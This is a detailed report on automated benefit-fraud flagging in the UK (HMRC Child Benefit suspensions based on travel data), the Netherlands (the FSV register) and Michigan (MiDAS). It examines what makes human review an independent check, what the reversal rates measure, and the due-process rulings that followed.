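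HMRC sent claimants' names, birth dates, addresses and National Insurance numbers to the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The Home Office compared them with details that airlines submit before passengers travel, and sent back a list of people who appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. The UK does not collect border control data on people leaving, and the systems the Home Office used for sharing held no border data on arrivals. In effect, an "absence" was a record of an outward flight with no record of a return flight in the next 12 weeks.

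Several ordinary events produce the same pattern. Some parents had booked a flight but never boarded it, including a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate, as reported in The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. Others flew out and came home by ferry or train. Families in Northern Ireland could fly from Belfast, return to an airport in the Republic of Ireland and drive home across the border.

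The Home Office warned HMRC that the travel data could not on its own establish where someone lived. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC allowed for this by having experienced staff check Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax, before contacting anyone. If they found signs that the parent was still working in the UK, they dropped the case and the payments continued.

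In August 2025 HMRC began a much larger rollout without this check at the start. In each case it opened an enquiry, suspended the payments immediately and wrote to the parent for proof of residence. Staff made each suspension by hand, so this was not auto-adjudication, but they acted on the travel match before they had any evidence from the family.

A November 2025 parliamentary answer (UK Parliament, 2025) stated that HMRC had left out the PAYE check to "streamline the process". According to the National Audit Office, the experienced staff HMRC had planned to use were not available in time, and HMRC considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. HMRC therefore moved the check to the end of the process, after the family's payments had already stopped. A workshop of operational and policy staff made this decision in May 2025, without a formal risk assessment.

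Two other changes made matters worse. HMRC sent people who had traveled to most European countries a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The travel data also covered the previous five years instead of the 12 months used in the pilot. HMRC had not planned this and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. Some claims were for children who had not been born at the time of the supposed absence.

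The National Audit Office compared the results of the pilot and the rollout as of April 2026:

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed because of PAYE evidence | 527 | 5,327 |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 |

HMRC removed the 527 pilot cases before it stopped any payments, but it had already suspended payments in all 5,327 such cases in the rollout. Including cases confirmed in other ways, 14,156 of the 23,794 families in the rollout (59%) were eligible or had a parent with evidence of continuing UK work.

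These totals are inexact in both directions. During the rollout HMRC began letting parents confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so it may have cleared some who did live abroad. Its simplified PAYE check was also less thorough than the pilot's. But HMRC's process was to end payments to people who did not reply, so the 9,010 may include eligible parents who missed the letters for the same reasons that claimants in Michigan and Australia did.

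Published counts also differ. The Detail reported about 13,700 wrongful suspensions, 9,600 ineligible families and 500 unresolved cases. HMRC's head told members of Parliament that payments had resumed for 17,048 families by the end of December, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). That is about 2,900 more than the National Audit Office's later total. This may be because HMRC restarted some payments before reaching a final decision, since by the end of December it had completed only 10% of the cases it eventually found ineligible.

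Restoring the missing PAYE check, the focus of press coverage, would have solved only part of the problem. If the check had removed the same 5,327 cases at the start, HMRC would still have suspended payments to 8,829 families it later confirmed as eligible, nearly half of the remaining 18,467 cases. PAYE does not cover self-employed people, and many parents have no job, so an empty payroll record does not show that a family has left the country.

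This problem had already appeared in the pilot. Even after the PAYE check, HMRC suspended 3,656 families' payments and found that 1,411 of them, or 39%, were eligible. HMRC saw the other 61% as confirmation that it was right to suspend payments immediately, because its other Child Benefit enquiries found fraud or error only 50% of the time. That comparison shows that travel data was a good way to choose which families to question, but it does not justify suspending their payments before they answer.

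### How HMRC corrected the suspensions

Calls from parents rose sharply in early October 2025, and by the middle of the month HMRC knew it had to act. But it opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week beginning October 20, more than in any other week, and did not stop opening them until the end of the month.

HMRC then ran the simplified PAYE check on the open cases and automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It apologized and gave parents four more weeks to reply. By the end of December it had finished 93% of the cases in which it found the family eligible, although it could not say how long families had waited on average for their money. As of April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. It paid only people who could show financial loss or distress, so the total leaves out anyone who did not ask. HMRC still cited the low number of complaints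 and payouts as a sign that the harm was limited.

An internal audit in December found that no senior official had been responsible for the scheme as a whole. The government board that had approved the data sharing did little to make up for this, because it mainly examined whether the sharing was lawful and secure. HMRC did not tell the board that it was dropping the PAYE check, and its agreement with the Home Office did not require it to tell the ministry. HMRC had received the Home Office's full warning about the data in 2023, but a staffing problem led it to remove the check that put the warning into practice.

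HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026. Parents now have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments. Staff check PAYE records first, and the travel data includes ferries and the Channel Tunnel. HMRC excludes Northern Ireland families who traveled to Ireland and cases in which the child was born after the absence. It opened 50 enquiries a week at first and 100 a week from late April, compared with thousands in the autumn.

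HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, against the £128 million it had expected from the first year. Much of the shortfall arose because HMRC opened fewer enquiries than planned, so it does not measure how much the errors cost.

### The Dutch fraud register and the label of intent

A flag can also lose its meaning as it moves between offices of one agency. From 2013 until February 2020, the Dutch tax administration kept a register of suspected fraud called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). Staff recorded tips and other signals in it, some from other public bodies. They also recorded requests for information, so a person could be listed because another authority had asked about her.

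More than 270,000 people were on the register, according to the Dutch Data Protection Authority, which fined the tax administration €3.7 million in April 2022. The regulator found that the tax administration had no legal basis for the register, held incorrect and outdated information in it, and kept entries for too long. It described serious consequences for people on the register, some of whom could not get a payment arrangement.

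Employees entered the signals in the FSV, and other employees looked them up. The FSV did not detect fraud itself. The administration had a separate risk model that automatically scored some benefit applications and selected those with high scores for staff to examine.

"Intent or gross negligence" (*opzet/grove schuld*) was another separate label. It meant that the administration blamed a person for the overpayment they had to repay, and staff decided who received it. A general rule then excluded anyone with the label from a repayment plan based on what they could afford, which could leave a poor family with monthly payments it could not make.

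As in Michigan, neither a flag nor the size of a debt was evidence of intent. The Dutch government later acknowledged that officials had applied the label to many people without good grounds, and it set up a compensation scheme for them.

### The case for sharing, and the checks it requires

Agencies have good reasons to use one another's data. A welfare office can learn about warrants only from the police, and HMRC had no reliable way to identify parents who had emigrated without telling it. In 2024–25 it overpaid an estimated £270 million in Child Benefit because of fraud and error. The alternative to matching travel records was to ask every family to confirm its eligibility regularly. The 23,794 enquiries in the first rollout involved about one family in 290, so nearly all families avoided having to fill in a form.

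Before the rollout, HMRC assessed that eligible families would face only a "small additional administrational burden". A letter telling families that their payments had already stopped imposed more than that, though a short letter asking where they lived might not have.

Shared data can also clear people. HMRC had collected its own PAYE records for tax, but it used them to restore payments to thousands of families within weeks. To use another body's list fairly, an agency should search as thoroughly for records that might contradict a match as for records that produce one.

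For each of these lists, the receiving agency needed a fact that the entry did not contain:

| Agency | What it had | What it needed to know | What it could have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan's welfare department and the Social Security Administration | A felony warrant | Whether this person was fleeing and, for food assistance, whether the police were actively seeking her | The police case file, the suspect's identity, the police's plans and the recipient's account |
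| Social Security Administration | A warrant alleging a parole or probation violation | Whether the person had broken the terms | The parole or probation officer's evidence, the result of any hearing and the person's reply |
| HMRC | An outward flight with no recorded return | Whether the parent still lived in the UK | Payroll and other travel records, then the parent's answer before stopping payment |
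| Dutch tax administration | A fraud signal or an unpaid debt | Whether the person had meant to mislead or been grossly negligent | Where the signal came from, what any investigation had found and what the person knew at the time |

Some of these checks take staff time, and the Michigan department might have struggled to call the police about all 4,562 people matched in the first two months. But Levy found that the department already required its child protection staff to verify information from the same police database before putting it in a report, for example by contacting the police or the prosecutor. She saw no reason it could not do the same before stopping someone's food assistance.

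## When human review is an independent check

The employee who verified Walter Barry's warrant looked it up again in the database that had produced the match. A person did review the match before the decision, but repeating the lookup could not show that the warrant was meant for someone else, while a call to the police could have.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer is an independent check only if she can see evidence that the flag did not use. In a wage case, this is usually a payslip or the employer's weekly report. In a fraud case, she also needs evidence of what the claimant knew at the time. She doesn't need these records at the start if she can request them and hold the case until they arrive.

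The reviewer must also be free to disagree with the flag. If the rules require her to find fraud whenever the reply field is blank, she has nothing to decide, however carefully she reads the file.

A reviewer also needs enough time for each case. Half an hour is enough to read a file but seldom enough to get an answer from an employer. The Michigan agency issued 60,324 fraud determinations and redeterminations between October 2013 and March 2015, according to an April 2016 state audit quoted in *“Robo-Fraud” Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases* (Gerdes, 2016). If a full-time reviewer can spend 1,500 hours a year on cases, half an hour for each finding would have occupied about 13 reviewers for those 18 months, and two hours for each would have occupied about 54.

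Finally, her decision has to stop the action, a power that Debra Singleton, who ran Michigan's benefit collection unit, did not have.

A weakness in any of these conditions reduces the value of the others, because an error has to get through every step before anyone corrects it:

share of wrong findings stopped = share of cases in which the reviewer examines the source record × chance that she then recognizes the error × chance that her disagreement takes effect

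The earlier example had 100 flagged people, 80 of whom the agency had not overpaid. With invented rates for each step, different reviewers would stop these numbers of wrong findings:

| Reviewer | Examines the source record | Recognizes the error | Disagreement takes effect | Wrong findings stopped, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all the conditions | 100% | 90% | 100% | 72 |
| Has time for only half the cases | 50% | 90% | 100% | 36 |
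| Has time for only half, and a manager rejects 30% of her disagreements | 50% | 90% | 70% | 25 |
| Applies the software's rules to the same screen | 0% | Does not arise | Does not arise | 0 |

If the final reviewer repeats the software's calculation with the same inputs, she will not catch errors in those inputs or in the rules, however experienced and conscientious she is. She might catch a programming fault that made the software depart from its rules, but in Michigan the rules themselves were the main problem.

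Some staff at the Michigan agency did gather their own evidence. Shemin Blundell, who directed its Fraud Investigation Unit from February 2016, testified that her agents occasionally took people to prosecution for working while claiming benefits, and that in those cases they met the employer and the claimant "one on one". She also testified that this work had nothing to do with administrative fraud findings, as the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recounts. In an administrative case, a claimant facing a penalty of four times the overpayment could get a form with boxes to tick instead of an interview.

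### The files of Patti Cahoo and Hyon Pak

Patti Cahoo collected benefits from January 12 to June 29, 2013. On May 2, 2014, an examiner with the username "robinson12" reviewed her file and opened a fraud case. MiDAS then posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her asking her to check it. She did not answer. She later admitted that she had periodically deleted the agency's emails and left its letters unread because she was no longer claiming benefits.

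More than a year later, on May 27, 2015, the agency found that Cahoo had quit her job for personal reasons the day before her benefits began, and that she had intentionally misled it. The examiner had started with the employer's account of how the job ended, which was some evidence that she was ineligible but not evidence of what she believed when she claimed benefits. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan attributed the fraud finding to her failure to respond. In its account of the file, the court mentions no interview with her or further inquiry to the employer.

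In Cahoo's case, the records document a person's judgement in raising a question, but not in answering it. The agency had a year, which was enough time to make a telephone call, but a case that spends a year in a queue may get no attention. An agency witness believed that an examiner had made the decision. If he was right, this second human step still added no evidence about intent.

Hyon Pak drew benefits from September 2011 to March 2012. In September 2012, he answered three questionnaires about two employers. On December 29, 2014, an employee typed his handwritten answers into MiDAS and opened the cases. About four hours later, "batch" moved them from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed", and the agency issued four fraud determinations the same day.

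At least one employee had therefore seen Pak's explanation, whereas nobody had seen one from Cahoo. Four hours was long enough to read it but probably too short to get two-year-old pay details from two companies. The employee may have only converted the handwritten answers into values that the logic tree could use, or may have weighed the answers and left MiDAS to process the decision. The agency eventually let Pak appeal late and reversed the findings, but the reversal doesn't show which happened, because a reviewer who reads everything can still be wrong.

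The system's log could not show whether an examiner had independently checked a case. The district court noted that human involvement could be established only if a staff member had edited the file. The log might therefore omit an examiner who read every page and agreed with the software, yet it would include one who typed in answers without considering them. A useful log would record which documents the reviewer opened, whom she contacted and the reasons for her decision.

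Bankruptcy judge James Boyd looked for much the same information in the case of Barrid Green, which Gerdes summarizes. The agency wanted the court to accept its fraud finding as already settled, but Boyd refused in an opinion issued after a trial. Nobody had identified the examiner or shown the examiner's qualifications. No evidence showed whether the examiner had considered Green's answers, how the examiner had weighed them or what standard of proof applied.

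Boyd instead decided the question himself on the trial evidence and reached the same result as the agency. Green had certified every week that he was not working while he had a part-time job with the City of Grand Rapids. He claimed an agency representative had told him to do this, but he could not name the representative and had not mentioned the conversation when the agency first questioned him. Green therefore still owed $7,984 in benefits and $31,416 in penalties after his bankruptcy. The trial was an independent check even though it did not change the result, because Boyd heard Green's explanation and could have rejected the fraud claim.

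Green's case also shows that software isn't to blame for every poor review. He applied in January 2010, and the agency first ruled that it had overpaid him about two years later, well before MiDAS went live.

### The consultant's proposal

CSG, the agency's consultant, had proposed that an examiner review each decision MiDAS recommended. But if the examiner disagreed with the software, "the issue will be pended and routed to a manager for approval".

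There are arguments for this rule. A disputed case would go on hold, so the recommendation could not become a debt in the meantime, and a manager might catch a careless examiner. As CSG worded it, the rule would also have required an examiner to get approval to find fraud when the software recommended clearing the claimant.

But an examiner could accept a recommendation without anyone's permission, while rejecting one took extra work and brought a superior's scrutiny. Michigan's logic tree produced a fraud finding whenever a reply was missing, so an examiner who distrusted that inference would usually have been asking her manager to clear a claimant. CSG had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud. A manager who took both pieces of advice would have had reason to distrust those requests.

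The agency never adopted the examiner's review, so nobody knows how often managers would have refused. If the agency had adopted it, managers could have checked a random sample of all decisions, including those in which the examiner agreed with the software. That would have kept the benefit of a second opinion without the lopsided incentive.

### Measuring deference

Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a computer's output when the evidence calls for more doubt. An agency can't measure it by counting how often examiners agree with the software, because a 95% agreement rate could mean that the software is right 95% of the time or that examiners have stopped reading the records.

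An experiment could separate these explanations. The agency would assign cases at random to two groups of examiners and give both groups the same source records, but show the software's recommendation to only one. Suppose the software recommended a fraud finding in every case. If examiners who don't see the recommendation find fraud in 30% of cases, and those who see it find fraud in 55%, showing the recommendation raised the rate of fraud findings by 25 percentage points.

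That difference measures influence, which isn't always harmful. Software may detect a pattern across thousands of claims that no examiner could see in one file, in which case some deference would improve her decisions. To test whether deference helps, the agency would also need cases with known answers, such as closed cases in which payslips and interviews had settled the facts. Even without an experiment, we can infer that deference probably didn't improve decisions about intent in Michigan. MiDAS had no way to determine whether a claimant meant to mislead anyone, so its recommendation could not have added any information about intent to what an examiner could see in the claimant's answers.

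### Michigan's re-reviews

In 2016 the agency, working with the US Department of Labor, reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that the automated system had flagged as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The computer had decided the cases they reviewed. The agency reversed 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Michigan Public's *State review* reported that the result prompted Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, to demand a review of the remaining cases.

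In *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency described the remaining cases as ones that the computer had identified but that later involved staff and contact with the claimant. By May 2017, the agency had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed.

The final count came that August, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Reviewers had asked whether the agency had overpaid the claimant and, if so, whether the claimant had tried to commit fraud. They covered only cases that nobody had appealed. The agency gave the final results as percentages, so the numbers of reversals in the last three rows are calculated from them:

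| Group | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer, first review (2016) | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, by May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Decided by computer, final count | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator, final count | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
| All unappealed cases, final count | 62,784 | about 44,100 | 70% |

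The final counts appear to include the earlier ones, so the rows should not be added together. The overall rate matches the Associated Press report in Michigan Public's *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017). The 85% figure covers only the fraud findings that the computer decided, but WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* (2017) applied it to all the original findings.

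The well-known 93% was therefore an early result, which later cases lowered. If all 22,427 cases from the first review are among the 40,195, the other 17,768 had about 13,200 reversals, a rate of 74%. This is an estimate because the agency's categories changed. In May it described about 28,000 cases as having some staff involvement, but in August it put only 22,589 in the investigator group. The total had also grown by more than 9,000 cases since the first review. The agency did not explain either change.

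### Appeals to administrative law judges

Judges outside the agency also reviewed some findings. According to FOX 17, the Michigan Office of the Auditor General reported in its February 2016 audit of MiDAS that judges had affirmed the agency in 8% of misrepresentation (fraud) cases and 21% of other cases. The other 92% of fraud cases included reversals, dismissals, modifications and remands, in which a judge sends a case back to the agency for another decision, so the station went too far in describing the people in those cases as presumed innocent.

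The agency later published a figure that looks much better for it: judges reversed or modified its decisions in 41% of all cases in the year to September 2016. Both figures can be right, because the later one covers every kind of dispute, mostly from after the agency had switched off automated fraud findings. As described, it also leaves out dismissals and remands, which count against the agency in the audit's figure.

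The 92% is close to the 93% from the agency's first review, but the two figures measure different things. The 92% covers only people who appealed. Someone who knows that she hid her wages has less reason to appeal, and someone who never received the notice can't appeal in time. Appeals resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from the automated period, or about 7% of those cases and the 62,784 unappealed ones combined. Judges could also hear testimony and see documents that the agency never had, so a reversal on appeal doesn't always mean that the agency misread its own file.

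### What the reversal rates measure

A reversal rate shows how often one decision-maker withdrew a fraud finding under the review's standard. It would equal the rate of false accusations only if the reviewers made no mistakes and no finding was upheld or reversed by default. The Michigan review had such defaults. For instance, it reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer sent weekly figures.

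The rate also doesn't show how many people owed nothing. The agency said that in most of the final reversals, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. In the May count, it found that only 5% of the reversals involved no overpayment. The share of people who owed nothing is probably higher, because a case reversed for lack of weekly wages leaves open whether the agency had overpaid the person. Still, "93% wrong" fairly describes the fraud labels in the first review but is a poor guide to how often the agency had overpaid people.

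The agency was also judging its own work. Fraud penalties and interest went into a state fund, where they had grown from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, Michigan Public reported. The legislature had just taken $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget. That gave the state a reason to keep fraud findings in place. Pressure to overturn them came from the Department of Labor, Congress, several lawsuits and new leadership that wanted to restore public trust. Without an outside body to recheck a sample, nobody can tell which pressure was stronger.

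It is tempting to compare the final rates and conclude that staff involvement cut the proportion of bad findings from 85% to 44%. But the agency had not assigned cases to staff at random. Cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant, so they probably contained more evidence from the start. A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that reviewers reverse 90% of findings that rest on silence and 35% of findings in cases where the claimant answered, whoever made the original decision. If 90% of the computer's cases and 15% of the staff's cases rest on silence, the reversal rates are:

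computer: 0.90 × 90% + 0.10 × 35% = 84.5%

staff: 0.15 × 90% + 0.85 × 35% = 43.25%

These rates are close to the real ones, even though staff made no difference in this example. Staff may have caught many errors, but the comparison can't show whether they did. It does show that some staff involvement was not enough, because the agency's own review did not uphold about 9,900 findings that it had referred to an investigator.

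The review could miss wrong findings too. Michelle Davison, whose questionnaire went to an old address, appealed late and won on May 8, 2017. The agency had re-reviewed her case before she appealed, but probably had not cleared her, since she still needed the appeal. In October 2017 WDET broadcast a complaint that the agency was still contesting requests to reopen cases from people who had not received the notice and learned of the finding more than a year later.

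### Would a person have prevented the harm?

The usual lesson drawn from MiDAS is that a human in the process would have prevented the false fraud findings. The argument depends on four premises:

1. The software made fraud findings without anyone examining the facts.
2. A person who examined a case would have found evidence that the fraud finding was wrong or unsupported.
3. She would have acted on that evidence instead of following the software or its rules.
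4. Her decision would have stopped the penalty and the collection.

The contractors FAST and CSG denied that the software had acted alone, calling auto-adjudication a "myth" and arguing that human examiners had decided at least four of the five plaintiffs' cases. The district court replied that the plaintiffs were challenging the rigid use of logic trees, which produced the same result whether an employee or MiDAS applied them. If the contractors were right, human involvement did not stop the findings from going out. The later appeal did not settle how much human involvement the Constitution requires. *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* explains that auto-adjudication was by then no longer part of the claims against the two remaining officials.

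Whether a reviewer would have found evidence depends on how far she looked. The April 2016 audit examined 60 fraud findings and reported that 46 concerned 22 claimants who had not answered the agency's questions. Their penalties totaled $184,795, or about $8,400 per claimant. A reviewer who opened those files would have found the same discrepancy and empty reply field that the software had. The auditors accepted that the agency had met the state and federal minimum, but thought further attempts to contact the claimants would have better ensured due process.

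More contact would have reached some people whose mail had been lost, but someone who ignores a letter may also ignore a telephone call. For those who still didn't answer, a reviewer who was free to disagree with the flag could have concluded that the agency had no evidence of intent, which is a reason to drop the fraud charge even if the overpayment was real.

The auditors also found that three of the seven listed reasons for expecting benefits, not counting "other", outweighed a claimant's denial of intent. They accepted that some responses appeared to prove intent but doubted that needing the money did. A reviewer could have done much of the checking here from the form alone, since it showed both the denial and the ticked reason.

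Some evidence suggests that people with discretion would have used it. CSG had complained that staff were reluctant to find fraud, and fraud accusations rose by 500% shortly after MiDAS arrived, according to an article by James Eland, Steve Gray and Amy Ruark in the same conference materials as Gerdes's paper. Fewer accusations don't necessarily mean more accurate ones. The state's auditors had earlier suspected the agency of missing millions of dollars in overpayments, so some of that reluctance may have let real fraud pass. Once the agency adopted the logic trees, staff applied them, as Davison's file suggests, and no longer had the discretion that had made examiners cautious.

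Staff warnings led the agency's director to switch off the automated findings, but only after almost two years, and the existing debts stayed in place. An examiner who can stop a doubtful case the day she sees it protects that claimant without having to persuade the director that the whole system is faulty.

Even a reviewer who only approves the software's output might have reduced the harm by delaying it, since sixty thousand findings take time to sign. But delay protects people according to their place in the queue, whether or not they committed fraud, and a manager under pressure can remove it by raising the daily target.

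The argument holds for a reviewer who meets the conditions, and mainly for the penalty. Suppose a claimant was overpaid $1,000 by mistake and the agency added the fourfold fraud penalty of $4,000. A reviewer who found no intent would reduce the debt from $5,000 to $1,000. The claimant would still owe the overpayment unless the agency waived it.

After the shutdown, the agency said that trained staff would investigate and decide every fraud case, and would contact the claimant or the employer for more information "if needed". That leaves the examiner to judge whether the information on her screen is complete, and an examiner who trusts it will not contact either of them. The agency could have avoided this problem by requiring contact whenever a fraud finding would otherwise be based on an unanswered form or an averaged wage.

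## Notice and a hearing before money is taken

Contacting a claimant before finding that she committed fraud is good investigative practice, and the US Constitution may also require it. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking a person's property without due process of law. In a benefit case, the agency must therefore tell the claimant what it alleges and give her a real chance to answer before it takes her money.

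In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the first appeal in the claimants' lawsuit over MiDAS, the Sixth Circuit said that a person who sues must establish that she had a property interest, that the state deprived her of it, and that the state did not give her adequate procedures first. Unemployment benefits, wages and tax refunds all count as property.

A person denied notice and a hearing does not have to prove that the agency was wrong about the debt. The Supreme Court recognizes unfair treatment by the government as a separate injury from wrongly losing money, and it can cause distress even when the debt is correct. Kristen Mendyk and Khadija Cole could therefore keep suing after admitting in settlements that they had committed fraud, although the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan expected the admissions to affect any damages.

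Fair notice makes it easier for a person to correct a mistake, but it does not ensure that anyone will. Hyon Pak lost his claim because he had received the agency's older questionnaires, which explained what his employer had reported. The judge considered that adequate notice, yet the agency later reversed its fraud findings against him.

### What the Supreme Court requires

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it ends someone's welfare payments. The recipient must have timely notice of the reasons and a chance to present evidence and arguments orally and to confront the witnesses against her. The Court stressed that people who depend on these payments may have nothing else to live on while they wait for a later hearing.

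In *Sniadach v. Family Finance Corp.* (1969), a creditor had used a procedure that froze part of a worker's wages before any court had ruled on the debt. The Supreme Court held that doing this without notice and a prior hearing violated due process.

Courts use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure a case requires. They weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistaken loss under the current procedure (and how much an added safeguard would reduce that risk), and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

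Courts do not put numbers into this test, but a rough version shows how it works. An added safeguard is worth having if:

reduction in the chance of a wrongful taking × amount at stake > cost of the safeguard

The Michigan agency billed Michelle Davison $6,962. If a telephone call cost $20 in staff time, calling claimants in cases like hers would only need to prevent a wrongful taking about once in 350 cases to be worthwhile (6,962 ÷ 20). At $20 each, calls for all 60,324 fraud determinations and redeterminations that the agency issued in its first 18 months with MiDAS would have cost about $1.2 million. This calculation understates the harm to the claimant, because losing $6,962 hurts a person without a job more than it hurts a state.

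Notice must also have a fair chance of arriving. Under *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950), the government must choose a method that someone who actually wanted to inform the person might use. In *Jones v. Flowers* (2006), a state sent notice of a tax sale by certified mail and the letter came back. The Supreme Court required the state to take a reasonable further step, but did not require it to search for a new address.

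### Michelle Davison's file

Davison received unemployment benefits in two periods, from May to November 2013 and from March to July 2014. The events that followed show several chances to tell her about the accusation:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around March 2014 | A former employer protests her eligibility |
| October 8, 2014 | The agency mails her a questionnaire |
| October 22, 2014 | It mails a determination that she was ineligible |
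| November 2014 | The determination comes back as undeliverable |
| December 29, 2014 | She telephones the agency with a new address |
| January 15, 2015 | The agency sends a fraud determination to the new address |
| About mid-2016 | She learns of the debt when the agency intercepts her federal tax refund |
| May 8, 2017 | She wins a late appeal |

According to a judge's separate opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, she learned of the debt about 18 months after the fraud determination. The complaint had dated the first seizure of her refunds to 2015.

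The agency could have reached her most easily in the spring of 2014. It had the employer's protest by about March and was paying her until July, so she had reason to open its letters. It waited about seven months after the protest to send the questionnaire, and by then the payments had ended.

The returned letter in November gave the agency good reason to doubt that she had seen the questionnaire, which it had mailed only two weeks before that letter. Under *Jones*, a state that knows its letter did not arrive has to try another way of notifying the person if it reasonably can.

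Davison solved the address problem herself when she called on December 29. The employee who took her call could have told her about the questionnaire or sent it again. With the usual 14 days for a paper reply, her answer would have been due on January 12, three days before the agency issued the fraud determination, so the agency could have given her the full 14 days without delaying its decision.

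If Davison received the January determination, she learned that the agency was accusing her of fraud, but probably not what she had done. The facts behind an overpayment were normally in a separate notice. Hers had been returned in November, and she would not have seen it unless the agency sent it again to her new address.

Some evidence suggests that she saw more than she remembered. The agency's records show that someone frequently checked her online account before and after the agency posted the October questionnaire and the January determination. She did not testify that she had read the notices and found them confusing. The district court left it to a jury to decide when she received them.

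A conversation on December 29 would have helped whether she had never seen the questionnaire or had seen it online without realizing that not answering would lead to a fraud finding. The employee could have told her that it existed or explained what would happen if she didn't answer. Better mail delivery would have helped only in the first case, and clearer wording only in the second.

A debt can also grow while the person doesn't know about it. The agency's restitution letters set interest at 1% a month. On Davison's full bill, 18 months of interest would come to about $1,250 without compounding. She might have contested the debt at the start if she had known about it.

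### 2019: the claimants' allegations

The main question in the first appeal was whether the claimants could sue individual agency officials for damages. Qualified immunity protects officials from such claims unless they violated a right that was already "clearly established", meaning that a reasonable official would have known the conduct was unlawful. In January 2019, the Sixth Circuit, which had to assume that the complaint's allegations were true, held that they described such a violation.

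The officials argued that none of the five claimants had lost current benefits because of a fraud finding. The judges answered that losing a tax refund, as Davison and Pak described, or being refused new benefits, as Patti Cahoo described, was also a loss of property.

The officials then pointed to the right to appeal, but the judges said it was not enough for two reasons. First, according to the complaint, the agency ended a person's right to benefits as soon as MiDAS found fraud, so any appeal came too late. A state can sometimes rely on a later remedy when an employee does something random and unauthorized, because it could not have planned a hearing beforehand. But MiDAS was carrying out the agency's normal procedure, which could have included a hearing. Second, the complaint alleged that most claimants did not learn of the finding until the time to appeal had passed.

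Finally, the officials argued that no earlier case had dealt with a computer system like MiDAS. The judges refused to require such a case, because a state could then escape liability whenever it used new technology to do something plainly unlawful. "MiDAS did not create itself," they wrote, and officials had enforced its findings.

The court rejected two other claims. The claimants argued that the agency denied them equal protection by treating them worse than people whose cases humans had reviewed before the agency adopted MiDAS. The judges replied that the agency had applied a poorly conceived policy to everyone, without singling the claimants out. The claimants' Fourth Amendment challenge to the seizures failed because no precedent had clearly established that the government needs a warrant to take assets for a debt when it does not intrude on anyone's privacy.

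In the due process ruling, the judges cited an error rate above 93% to show the risk of mistakes. The complaint had attributed that rate to a report by the state's Auditor General. The claimants' lawyers later conceded that the state had never produced one and that they had relied on news articles from 2016 and 2017. The agency's own 2016 review found the same rate, but officials could not have known that when they accused these claimants from 2013 to 2015.

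### 2021: the forms themselves

In March 2021, after the parties had exchanged evidence, Judge David Lawson of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that the questionnaire gave "almost no notice whatsoever" of the alleged misconduct. A claimant who doesn't know which job, weeks or wages the agency is questioning can't choose the right payslip to send.

His reasoning follows the *Mathews* test. Claimants could lose money they needed for food and rent. The state gained little or nothing by leaving out the reason for its suspicion, since it has no legitimate interest in accusing honest people. The agency could have added a basic explanation by changing a form letter. Its earlier questionnaires had included such an explanation, which is good evidence that it was practical.

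Even a clear notice can come from an agency that has already made up its mind. In the older form, the agency told Pak that his employer had provided enough documentation "to prove an overpayment", and that this would result in a fraud finding. He knew what he had to answer, but the wording gave him little reason to think his answer would matter.

The state argued that the claimants had not found the forms confusing. Lawson replied that they had understood the words, but not necessarily why the agency suspected them. The state also quoted auditors who had called most of its letters clear. Lawson pointed out that, in the same audit, the auditors had told the agency to give claimants the facts and reasoning behind such accusations.

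Lawson thought the notice explaining the overpayment was adequate, but found that it came too late because the agency had already ended the claimants' right to benefits, demanded repayment and imposed penalties.

Even so, Lawson did not rule that the remaining claimants had won. A defective form harms a person's ability to answer only if it affects what she does, and the evidence on that was mixed. Between Cahoo's first questionnaire and her fraud determinations a year later, someone checked her online account 22 times. She testified that she had probably seen the documents but might not have read them. He left to a jury whether the forms had affected what claimants did, and what part Sharon Moffet-Massey, the agency's director, and Stephen Geskey, the head of its policy group, had played in approving them.

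Differences like these had also kept the case from becoming a class action. The agency used the same forms for thousands of people, but whether each person had received notice depended on individual facts. Lawson refused to certify a class in December 2020. A month later, Suzette Heathcote asked to join the lawsuit and represent a class. MiDAS had averaged her wages over a whole quarter, though she had worked for only part of it. Lawson refused her request because she had waited almost four years, during which her lawyer had been content to let others sue on behalf of the tens of thousands affected. The Sixth Circuit later agreed with him.

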